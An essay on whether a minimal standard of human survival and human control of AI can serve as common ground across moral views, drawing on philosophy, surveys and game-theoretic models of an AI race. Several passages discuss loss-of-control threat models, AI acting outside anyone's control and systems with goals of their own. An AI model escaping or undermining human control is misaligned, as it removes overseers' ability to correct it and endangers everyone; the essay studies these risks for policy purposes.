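# Minimal survival standards as a basis for agreement amid moral disagreement

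## The argument and the terms it uses

Any policy on artificial intelligence applies to people who disagree about religion, politics and what makes a life go well. Nobody has found a picture of a good future that they all share, and nobody seems close to finding one. The problem also arises in engineering AI systems. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on whether international law obliges states to regulate AI, points out that anyone who wants AI to follow human values must first say which values those are, and asks "Whose values should count?"

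Some writers propose a formula broad enough for everyone to accept. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers "People-Centered and AI for Good" as the foundation for a global consensus. It also reports that small groups of countries are increasingly writing their own exclusive rules. Governments can easily sign the formula because each can use its own idea of "good".

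Others ask for much less. They propose what amounts to a minimal survival standard, under which an AI transition (the passage to a world in which AI does most of what human minds do now) is acceptable only if humanity survives and humans keep control. No promised benefit makes up for failing this standard. Meeting it may not be enough, since a transition could do so and still leave most people poor or unfree.

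### The four premises

The argument for building policy on this standard runs as follows.

1. Almost every value system needs humanity to survive.
2. Almost every value system needs humans to keep control of AI.
3. People can agree on these two points without agreeing on anything else.
4. Governments and companies can write that agreement into policies and red lines (flat prohibitions) that rivals will keep.

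If the first premise is false and many value systems can do without humans, people who hold them have no reason of their own to join the agreement. The argument that they need to survive because dead people control nothing then loses its starting point. The premise includes "almost" because a few exceptions would do less damage, though how much depends on who they are. One head of a large AI company who would welcome replacement by machines could affect AI policy a great deal, even if a dozen philosophers with the same view would make little difference.

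If survival is a common need but human control of AI is not, common needs support only a survival-only standard, which gives different answers from the minimal survival standard. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* sorts the possible outcomes by whether people can control a very powerful AI and whether the AI behaves well towards them. In one of the four cases, the AI has escaped all control but makes human lives better. A survival-only standard accepts this case, which the minimal survival standard rejects. The minimal standard does accept the case in which AI sometimes acts against human interests but people can step in and correct it. Anyone who defends the minimal standard therefore has to defend control separately, either as protection against an AI that turns out badly or as something people want for itself.

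The third premise fails if the parties cannot settle what survival and control require without settling who holds power afterwards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda with a minimal goal in its title, shows some sign of this problem. It aims to avoid loss of control, misuse and great-power war, as well as authoritarian lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship. Many governments would agree to the first three aims but question the last.

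On the fourth premise, everyone could sincerely want survival and control and still end up with no rule that anyone keeps. The meeting of the American and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi Jinping as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this. Yet Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting Donald Trump also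 told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. These positions are compatible, because two states can keep a promise to each other without a world regulator, but the fourth premise then needs some other way of turning a shared wish into a rule that each side trusts the other to follow.

Such rules also have drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, acknowledges that under its terms the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections may leak secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and some routes to authoritarian abuse would open up. A government that strongly wants to survive could still find any one of these unacceptable.

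The fourth premise can also be true with little support from the other three. Two rivals that fear each other's AI may both keep a rule for reasons unrelated to moral consensus. Only a few states can build the most advanced systems, so a workable red line may need far fewer signatories than "almost every value system" suggests.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

The minimal survival standard counts only living humans, so extinction here means the death of all humans. People who discuss the subject often use a different definition. In March 2025 Toby Tremlett hosted a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), in which "our extinction" meant the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. Under that definition, an AI that killed everyone and carried on would count as a survivor. Partly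 for this reason, one participant put the chance of extinction in that sense well below 1 per cent this century. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, doubted that AI successors would matter morally and put the chance at about 90 per cent unless the world enforces a moratorium. The definition accounts for some of the gap between their estimates, though they also disagree about much else.

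Existential catastrophe is the wider term, covering extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, describing an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*). An existential catastrophe could leave everyone alive. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes.

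The two terms support very different amounts of agreement, as a case that the philosopher William MacAskill put to the symposium shows. In the future he called "Common-sense Eutopia", the population is very large and very happy, war is over, and the Earth is a natural paradise. People can do almost anything they like as long as they harm nobody. However, this society never leaves the solar system, and it ends with the Sun in about five billion years.

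MacAskill estimates that civilisation could in principle reach about 10^22 stars. If value grows in proportion to the resources that happy people use, a society confined to one star achieves less than one part in 10^22 of the possible value. Permanent confinement would then look like an extremely drastic loss of potential, and so like an existential catastrophe. On that view, it would even be better to accept near-certain extinction in return for a one in 10^22 chance of an ideal society across all the stars than to remain confined. MacAskill found this conclusion "wild". Another participant, Lukas Gloor, liked the confined future because it gives people alive today continuity for themselves and those they love.

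Almost anyone on either side would choose Eutopia over everybody dying next year, so both sides can agree on the goal "prevent extinction." They can agree on "prevent existential catastrophe" only until somebody asks what humanity's potential is. The forum post *existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus* argues more generally that most ethical views would give priority to preventing extinction, while the priority of preventing other permanent losses depends on what counts as desirable development. The post gives no count to support its claim about "most" ethical views, but its claim about other permanent losses hardly needs one.

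### Control, superintelligence and red lines

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it at acceptable cost. Official definitions differ in detail. This one is close to the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, which describes AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, expert opinion on how likely this is "varies greatly".

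If one dictator commands every powerful AI system in the world, someone is still in control. The definition says "anyone's," so it does not count this case as a failure.

Loss of control over AI would not necessarily kill anybody. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) predicts outcomes of varying severity, from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, whereas *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes human extinction as the likely result. If the second view is right, the first two premises are nearly the same, and anybody who wants to live has enough reason to want control.

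*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control, so loss of control does not require a machine that rebels. This widens the standard considerably. A government could breach it by handing over one decision after another to software that decides better than its officials, even if every system behaved as its makers intended. It is unclear how much delegation would be too much. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that work on the subject often fails to define control or specify what people would lose. Until someone does, two parties can both endorse human control and mean different things by it.

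Superintelligence here means AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Trump administration, however, uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, and after a September 2026 summit the White House said that Xi had agreed to the term too, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When American officials speak of keeping "SI" out of autonomous military action, they mean existing systems as well as hypothetical ones.

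A red line is an agreed prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that applies whatever benefits that use or behaviour might bring. Ordinary regulation, by contrast, weighs benefits against harms case by case. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal of 2025, asked governments to agree on such prohibitions.

### Where the argument comes from

Scott Alexander (2022), a blogger widely read among people who worry about AI, offered an early version of the argument as advice about persuasion. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, he argued that campaigners should stop opening with longtermism, the view that society should do much more to protect future generations. Telling people that they and everyone they know might die raises the alarm without asking them to accept any controversial philosophy. It also shifts the debate to whether the danger is real, which is the question that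 most needs settling. Alexander used the label "existential risk", but the appeal comes entirely from extinction, because people can object to being killed without a theory of humanity's potential.

The best-known use of the approach came a year later. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and the remedies. Hendrycks said that a menu of thirty interventions "dilutes the message".

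More than 350 people signed at the start, including the heads of the rival companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories also include a member of the US Congress, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Albert Efimov of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged that Meta's leaders had not signed. Roose described sceptics who thought the technology was too immature to pose an existential threat and worried more about biased and incorrect answers.

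The statement is decent evidence that people with different politics and rival employers can endorse the goal of preventing extinction. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because it does not mention control, give a probability, or prohibit anything, and its signatories were individuals, who could not commit a state. Roose noted at the time that several of the signatories were racing to build the technology they were warning about.

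Participants in later forum discussions made the point about coordination directly. At the 2025 symposium, a participant writing as OscarD proposed that preventing extinction will motivate a broader coalition than changing the long-run direction of civilisation. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, gave a reason he called cynical and oversimplified, that attempts to change that direction are long-term power grabs by people with a particular set of values. In 2026, a reader responding to *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026) argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on any decision that locks in particular values, or even on a procedure for deciding. The reader thought avoiding catastrophe is easier to coordinate on because it does not commit anyone to a particular future, or at least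 does not seem to. A critic of the whole approach would say that it does commit people to one and only seems not to.

### The easiest target and the best one

These writers mostly claim that survival is the easiest thing to agree on. People often take them to mean that survival is also the best thing to aim for, but either claim can be true without the other. The second claim is close to Maxipok, which MacAskill and Assadi reject. Maxipok is Bostrom's rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

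In reply to OscarD, MacAskill accepted that preventing extinction has the broader appeal and estimated its value to Americans. US agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, so cutting each American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $10,000 per person, or more than $1 trillion for the country. In the same discussion, Christopher Clay thought the figure reflects a government's wish to avoid blame rather than public feeling, and Tremlett objected that its designers had much smaller trade-offs in mind. MacAskill argued that if governments and voters have such a strong motive to prevent extinction, they will probably do more about it as the danger becomes clearer. In MacAskill's view, an extra person or dollar may therefore achieve more on questions they ignore, such as what values a surviving civilisation ends up with.

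That reasoning is about where a philanthropist should put the next dollar. A diplomat looking for terms that two hostile governments will both accept has a different problem, and broad appeal is most of what matters there. But in a 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill raised another worry that applies to diplomats too. A campaign that promotes a means in place of its real goal can win recruits who then act in ways that don't serve that goal. People who are told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which doesn't help animals. Similarly, some people who are told only that AI might kill them will decide that the risk is small next to what aligned AI could do for them personally, and push to build it faster.

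Whether survival is the easiest thing to agree on is an empirical question, and the early evidence was mixed. MacAskill cited message tests from around 2022, before ChatGPT, in which "longtermism" and "existential risk" were about equally popular with the educated public, while AI ranked last among roughly ten dangers that people wanted government to prepare for. By May 2023, the Center for AI Safety could cite a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. David Moss, another participant in the symposium, suggested that the answer might also differ between slogans and policies: people may prefer "reducing risk of extinction" to "longtermist trajectory change" as a phrase, but still prefer "promoting democracy" to "reducing risk from AI" as a policy. He added that his team's initial work did not suggest this.

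## Why survival serves almost any set of values

People with opposed aims often need the same things to pursue them. A missionary and a casino owner both need money and legal rights. The philosopher John Rawls built part of his theory of justice on this. He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own class, race, religion or even their aims in life. Rawls thought they could still choose rationally, because they know they will need what he called primary social goods, which include money, basic freedoms, opportunities, and a standing in society that lets people respect themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* makes the same point about personal security and the absence of social chaos, which almost anyone needs for a good life.

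An all-purpose good is useful for almost any goal, so people with different goals all have reason to want it. Staying alive is an obvious candidate, and the survival of humanity is a less obvious one. Rawls's all-purpose goods are things people need for their own plans of life, and nobody alive today needs there to be people in the year 2300 in the way that they need an income. His idea therefore covers a catastrophe that would kill people now living, which is what most campaigners on AI warn about, but the case for preventing extinction in the further future needs other arguments.

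### A template for almost any good

Gavin Leech (2018), in *Existential risk as common cause*, made a broader argument. Someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living has a reason to reduce the risk of all life ending, because nobody would experience art again. The reasoning doesn't depend on art, and Leech proposed applying it to more than a hundred other values from a list by the researcher Caspar Oesterheld. The list includes communism and property, obedience and free will, and also greed, crime and racism.

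Leech was writing about the end of all life, however, whereas the minimal survival standard is about humans. Family and friendship between people would end with the last human, but knowledge, technology and achievement might continue if the machines that killed everyone went on to do science. The template therefore gives someone who cares mostly about those last three things a weaker reason to insist that humans survive.

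A reader of Leech's essay also noticed that the same template can support extinction, as a way of ending suffering, cruelty or injustice. Leech replied that almost everyone cares about some good thing. The reader answered that even more people care about some bad thing, so the conclusion depends on how people weigh the two.

### When survival comes first

A little arithmetic makes the weighing clearer. Suppose that, by a person's own values, extinction scores e and the future scores s on average if humanity survives. If the chance of survival is p, the whole prospect is worth ps + (1 − p)e. Raising the chance of survival by d makes it worth (p + d)s + (1 − p − d)e. The gain is the difference between the two:

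d(s − e)

The gain is positive whenever s is higher than e. This excludes only people who expect the future to be no better than extinction, such as antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring new people into the world. People don't need to score outcomes on a common scale. A monk and a venture capitalist can use different units, and both will want a higher chance of survival as long as each scores survival above extinction.

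This person wants humanity to survive but may still do better by working on something else. Suppose s − e is 100 and d is 0.001, so the gain is 0.1. If the same effort would bring 0.3 when spent directly on art or malaria nets, either would be a better choice than working on survival. Survival would come first only if d were above 0.003 or s − e were above 300.

The d in the formula is an absolute change. As Thorstad (2023) explains in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a "20% reduction" in risk can mean a fall from 10 to 8 per cent or from 30 to 10 per cent. Only the second gives a d of 0.2. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, achieving the 0.001 in the example requires removing one hundredth of that risk.

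Leech knew that the template alone does not make survival a priority. Extinction also has to be fairly likely fairly soon, and people have to be able to do something about it. His readers disagreed about how much people can do. One cited a model in which reducing existential risk costs about $100,000 per life saved, compared with $3,500 for a malaria charity. This reader was thinking of person-affecting views, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, often those who already exist. Another cited an estimate of $3 to $1,000 per life in the present generation for work on AI. Two people with identical values could reach opposite conclusions about priority if they accepted different estimates.

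Governments can agree on a policy without ranking survival above all their other aims. A government can sign a rule against some dangerous kind of AI as long as it judges that it gains more from the rule than it gives up.

### Do moral theories converge?

The formula suits consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, but many people don't think that way. Deontologists hold that duties and rights matter as well, and virtue ethicists start from good character. In *Moral Agreement on Saving the World*, published on Practical Ethics, the philosopher Theron Pummer argued that all three groups should consider it very important to reduce existential risk.

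Consequentialists who care about future people have reason to value survival because there could be so many of them. Pummer thinks this arguably holds even if each future person counts for only 0.001 per cent as much as somebody alive now. On a person-affecting view, existing people still have a lot to lose, and more if medicine greatly lengthens their lives. Deontologists and virtue ethicists also give some weight to results, so they have strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe, at least when doing so does not greatly harm others or their own character.

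Egoists are harder to persuade. Someone who wants only pleasure for themselves has little reason to care what happens after they die. Pummer replies that this kind of egoism is not a serious view, because it implies that the owner of a ring of invisibility ought to hurt the poor badly whenever doing so is slightly more fun than helping them. A more sophisticated egoist has more reason to care, because they count a meaningful life as part of their own good, and meaning depends partly on other people.

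Pummer draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that most of what makes people's lives go well depends on the existence of later generations. On this view, a person's life contains far less well-being if the world ends a year after they die. For example, a scientist who spends thirty years on a treatment that will take another fifty to finish is counting on people she will never meet. Scheffler's argument does not require a duty to future people or a vast number of them, and a few more centuries of ordinary human life might be enough. It also partly fills the gap left by primary goods, because it gives people alive now a personal stake in what happens after they die. It is less convincing for pleasures that don't depend on the future, such as a good dinner.

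Pummer claims agreement only among "minimally plausible" views, so the convergence he finds depends partly on which views he counts. He rules out simple egoism and considers it fairly implausible to give much more weight to suffering than to happiness. That may be good philosophy, but political agreement also involves people with implausible views, since they vote and run companies too.

People who find Pummer's reasoning unconvincing may have other reasons to want humanity to survive. Toby Ord gives five in *The Precipice* (2020). Extinction would kill everyone alive. It would cut off humanity's whole future, which Ord considers the weightiest reason. It would destroy the traditions, languages and art that earlier generations handed on. Letting it happen would show that humanity as a whole lacked prudence and patience. And if there is no other intelligent life in the universe, the loss would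 have cosmic significance. A conservative who is unmoved by trillions of hypothetical people may care a great deal about inherited traditions. Ord opens his chapter on the subject by quoting the philosopher Annette Baier on seeing oneself as an heir to family, nation and culture.

Contractualists recognise fewer of these grounds. On their theory, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Finneron-Burns (2020), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for calling extinction wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would disappear, existing people would suffer or die, and existing people would be psychologically traumatised. She accepts only the last two, since people who never exist cannot reject anything. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that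 merely possible people may have claims too. The dispute matters mainly for a painless ending in which people contentedly stopped having children, because Finneron-Burns's reasons would have little force there. An AI that killed everyone would wrong billions of existing people on either account.

### Honouring a value and promoting it

Leech excluded Kantians, Aristotelians and some religious believers from his argument, drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between honouring a value (living by it) and promoting it (making it more common in the world). Someone who honours honesty tells the truth, while someone who promotes it might tell one lie to prevent ten. Extinction would end honesty, but this creates no obvious new duty for someone who only honours it.

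Pummer holds that any plausible theory includes some promotion. Leech could not see how a theory of honouring could include any without turning into rule-utilitarianism, on which people follow rules because the rules have good results. This doubt seems too strong, since plenty of deontologists accept a duty to help others without deriving it from total welfare. But such a duty usually leaves people free to choose whom they help and how much, so it is a much stronger reason to want humanity to survive than to put survival first.

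Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, found a stricter duty in the work of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas thought that people can discover God's law through their natural inclinations, one of which is to have children. Individuals may stay celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue, and it would fail in that duty completely and permanently if it wiped itself out. Aquinas also considered pride the gravest sin and held that decisions over life and death belong to God. Humanity would be guilty of pride on an enormous scale if it killed itself with technology it wrongly thought it could control. In Aquinas's view, humans are also the only physical creatures that bear God's image, so creation would lose its most valuable part if they died out.

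Believers might answer that God will not let humanity go extinct. Riedener replies that believers still check their brakes and stop at red lights. They might also point out that nobody intends extinction, and that Aquinas allowed people to cause harm they foresee but don't intend, if the good at stake is large enough. But Aquinas also required due care, so in Riedener's example, a driver may not speed over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting.

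Riedener concludes that Christians have a perfect negative duty here, like the duty not to kill. People must always respect such a duty, and they cannot make up for neglecting it by giving more to the poor. Survival therefore gets priority without anyone having to calculate d(s − e). But Thomists may not lie, steal or kill to reduce the risk, limits that a strict utilitarian would not accept. The duty applies most clearly to extinction that people cause, for example through an AI catastrophe. Failing to stop an asteroid might be less grave.

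Not every Christian will accept the premises. Riedener mentions, for example, that St Paul seems to have thought universal celibacy would be best. Riedener also thinks non-religious people could hold versions of the same ideas, as long as they believe humanity has a role to fulfil, limits to respect and a special value.

### What counts as saving the world

One reader complained that Pummer had never explained what saving the world means, leaving it unclear, for example, whether it would be acceptable for humanity to fade out after evolving into another species. If saving the world means keeping everyone's well-being above some level, people who care only about well-being will trivially agree, but others may object. If it means satisfying every interest that matters morally, everyone will agree, but only because that describes what any moral theory is for. Similarly, Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’*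 notes that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways, with no clear agreement on what it means.

Pummer replied that he meant a catastrophe that wipes out all sentient life on Earth within a short time, such as a large enough asteroid impact. He had claimed only that preventing this is very important, and had left open how it compares with other things people could do. That answer is definite and not trivial, but he added that he cares about sentient and intelligent life rather than humanity as such. Riedener set aside cases in which another form of intelligence replaces humans, and left open whether humanity would betray its purpose or fulfil it by turning into a non-human AI. Leech's template was about the end of all life.

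All three arguments are therefore weakest if humans die and something intelligent carries on, which AI makes possible. The better reason to insist on *human* survival is the simpler one that Finneron-Burns keeps, which is that people alive now would suffer and die.

### How much is at stake

Some consequentialists say that survival must come first because s − e is astronomically large. Bostrom imagined a billion people at a time living on Earth for another billion years, which gives 10^16 future lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that more happy people make the world better, but still thinks such calculations are mistaken.

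One mistake is to treat d as small. In Bostrom's example, d is the change in humanity's chance of surviving all ten million centuries. For that chance to reach even one in 100 million, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Many of the same writers put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent. Achieving even a d that looks tiny would therefore take an immense reduction in risk, mostly in centuries that nobody alive can do much about.

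Other dangers also reduce the value of preventing any one catastrophe. If the total risk stays at 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, so preventing one catastrophe adds little time. Thorstad reworked an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that cuts biological risk by a hundredth. In one of their models, the programme costs $18 to $50 for each year of life it saves. With a 20 per cent background risk, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers the risk only in its own century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. Good global health charities save a year of life for about $100. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, though, and in the most favourable model, with a background risk of 1 per cent, biosecurity still costs only $13 to $50 per year of life.

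Bostrom's population figure is doubtful too. If birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, as some demographers expect, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live. MacAskill has used a figure of 50 quadrillion.

Defenders of the large numbers can reply that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, as Ord believes. Thorstad mostly leaves that possibility aside, and his population estimates do not include digital minds. Even if he is right about everything, s is still above e, because thirty billion future lives are several times the number of people alive today. But it could no longer be argued that the stakes are so vast that almost any d is enough. Scheffler, Finneron-Burns and Riedener never relied on that argument.

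### How ordinary people judge extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports that 78 per cent of a US sample of 183 people said human extinction would be bad. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the need to prevent it at 6.0 on average.

The main experiments adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst, and most put no catastrophe first, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people second, and one that kills everyone last. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first difference is greater if you count deaths, but anybody thinking mainly of the lost future should choose the second, because only extinction rules out a recovery. The researchers describe people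 who choose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

They tried the question on 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students, and gave some groups altered versions. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | British adults | US adults | Oxford students |
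| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors go on to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the altered versions raised the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, although the sterility result in the US sample was not statistically significant. Among people who named existential risk as their most important cause, the share was 86 per cent in the plain version, but only 28 people answered that question.

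Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. The rise after a reminder is consistent with this, but it could also have occurred because participants took the reminder as a hint about which answer the researchers thought important. Counting mainly the people who die is also a respectable moral position. Either way, most people's concern is not specific to extinction, so a treaty to prevent catastrophes that kill most of humanity would probably appeal to them almost as much as one to prevent extinction.

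In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) repeated the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad, but not the comparison between 80 and 100 per cent. In two US samples, 69 and 66 per cent said extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, as did 70 per cent in a Chinese sample. Fewer than one in ten in any sample called it good. Between 21 and 27 per cent said it would be neither, which is a large share if survival is supposed to serve "almost every" value system.

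In these surveys, the priority people gave to reducing the risk of extinction depended on how they were asked. When the question mentioned no alternatives, 63 per cent of one US sample agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. Another US sample ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

The researchers also tried to change people's priorities. They gave one group 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value (multiplying how good or bad each outcome is by its probability, then adding up the results). The training did not make people give extinction more priority over issues such as healthcare and education, and it lowered their median estimate of extinction risk from 12 to 5 per cent. In another experiment, people first considered a threat to a city of one million. This roughly halved the level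 of risk at which they said extinction should become the top priority, from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but again did not change their actual priorities.

In the original surveys, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and thought the chance would have to be 30 per cent for extinction to become the top priority. The median Chinese answers were 15 and 40 per cent. Coleman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two countries on either question, but the Chinese sample had only 143 participants, all from an online panel, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

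## Why rival powers might each want humans to stay in control

People have to be alive to pursue any goal, but they might still get much of what they want after losing control of AI. A kind and capable system could cure their diseases and otherwise leave them alone. Human control is useful mainly as protection in case things go wrong, so people who expect AI to treat them well have less reason to insist on it.

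While people remain in control, they can undo a bad decision. They can also change their minds about what they want. For example, a society that had given an AI its final instructions in 1800 might have had trouble abolishing slavery later. And groups that lose one dispute can keep bargaining over the next.

Option value is the value of keeping choices open. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a simple version of the argument for preserving it. Our descendants will be better placed to decide than we are, so keeping them in charge has almost no downside and could do a lot of good. For example, they could choose not to settle space if they concluded that doing so would cause too much suffering. The post argues that people give this argument far too much weight, because an option is only valuable if whoever holds it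 uses it well, and future decision-makers may be careless or cruel.

Governments can value keeping their options open without such faith in their descendants. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to avoid strategic disaster and keep as many long-term options as possible for its decision-makers, whatever course AI takes.

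But those options belong to American decision-makers. "Humans in control" always means particular humans. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligence strong enough to dominate other countries would give the few people who command it the same advantage over their fellow citizens, making a coup far more likely. If a superintelligence answers to a handful of officials in Washington, people in China get very little option value from it, and most Americans may not get much more.

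### Four outcomes for two rivals

A race to superintelligence between two rival powers could end with either power dominant, a negotiated balance, or AI outside anyone's control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that no state has an interest in its rival losing control, because the escaped system would endanger everyone. The two powers disagree about the other outcomes, which differ in who holds power.

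Many governments would probably prefer their own dominance to any other outcome, but pursuing it means entering a race that could end in defeat, war or loss of human control. A deal is still possible if both sides prefer a balance of power to the risks of racing, and if neither expects to do better by cheating.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, calculates when a state would gain by cheating. Suppose the present situation scores 0, winning scores 1, and doom scores −D. If the rival has stopped, a state that builds superintelligence wins with probability 1 − q and causes doom with probability q. The expected value of cheating is then (1 − q) − qD, which is negative whenever q is above 1/(1 + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, cheating is a mistake when the risk of doom is above 10 per cent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the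 threshold is 1 per cent. The formula doesn't include the harm of losing to the rival, because a rival that has stopped cannot win.

If a government doubts that its rival has stopped building, the case for pausing depends heavily on how bad losing would be. Suppose the risk of doom is 20 per cent, doom scores −9, the rival's victory scores −1, and two builders are equally likely to finish first. Pausing is then the better choice if the government thinks the rival is at least 44 per cent likely to be pausing too. If the rival's victory also scores −9, that threshold rises to 80 per cent.

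In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if the United States holds back. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance at least as bad as loss of control, they will build. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

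A deal also fails if one side believes that it alone can keep control. It then sets its own q close to zero, so cheating looks almost as good as certain victory. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a milder version of this argument. He thought that a healthy American lead would leave time to get safety right and let the United States negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first, that Washington could impose its terms without unacceptable losses, and that it would use its lead to work on safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes a more basic objection, that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so a state that tries to dominate through them may be following a fundamentally flawed strategy. Even so, a government that overestimates its ability to keep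 control will refuse the deal.

### A model in which a moratorium pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interests. Their model has two players, a Frontrunner and a Laggard. Each chooses once between racing, with standard safety measures, and pausing, which means stopping temporarily to make the technology as safe as possible. The game ends in a safe win for one state, which is a safe loss for the other, or in a catastrophe for both. Five quantities determine what each state should do:

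- Δ is the Frontrunner's lead in capability.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win scores 1 and a safe loss scores 1 − W.
- C is the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe win. A catastrophe scores −C.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the less a lead counts.
- s is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The 15 per cent risk is a rough estimate from surveys of AI researchers.

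If both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both pause. A state does best to keep a mutual pause if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × r − 1

and to pause even against a rival that races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × r − 1

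Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent, but 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe. That leaves a 69 per cent chance of a safe win and a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, so breaking the pause is worth about 0.69 − 0.12C, which is less than the 0.5 from pausing if C is above 1.59.

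| Cost of losing control (C) | Each state's best choice |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1.59 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 1.59 to 8.86 | Do whatever the rival does |
| Above 8.86 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

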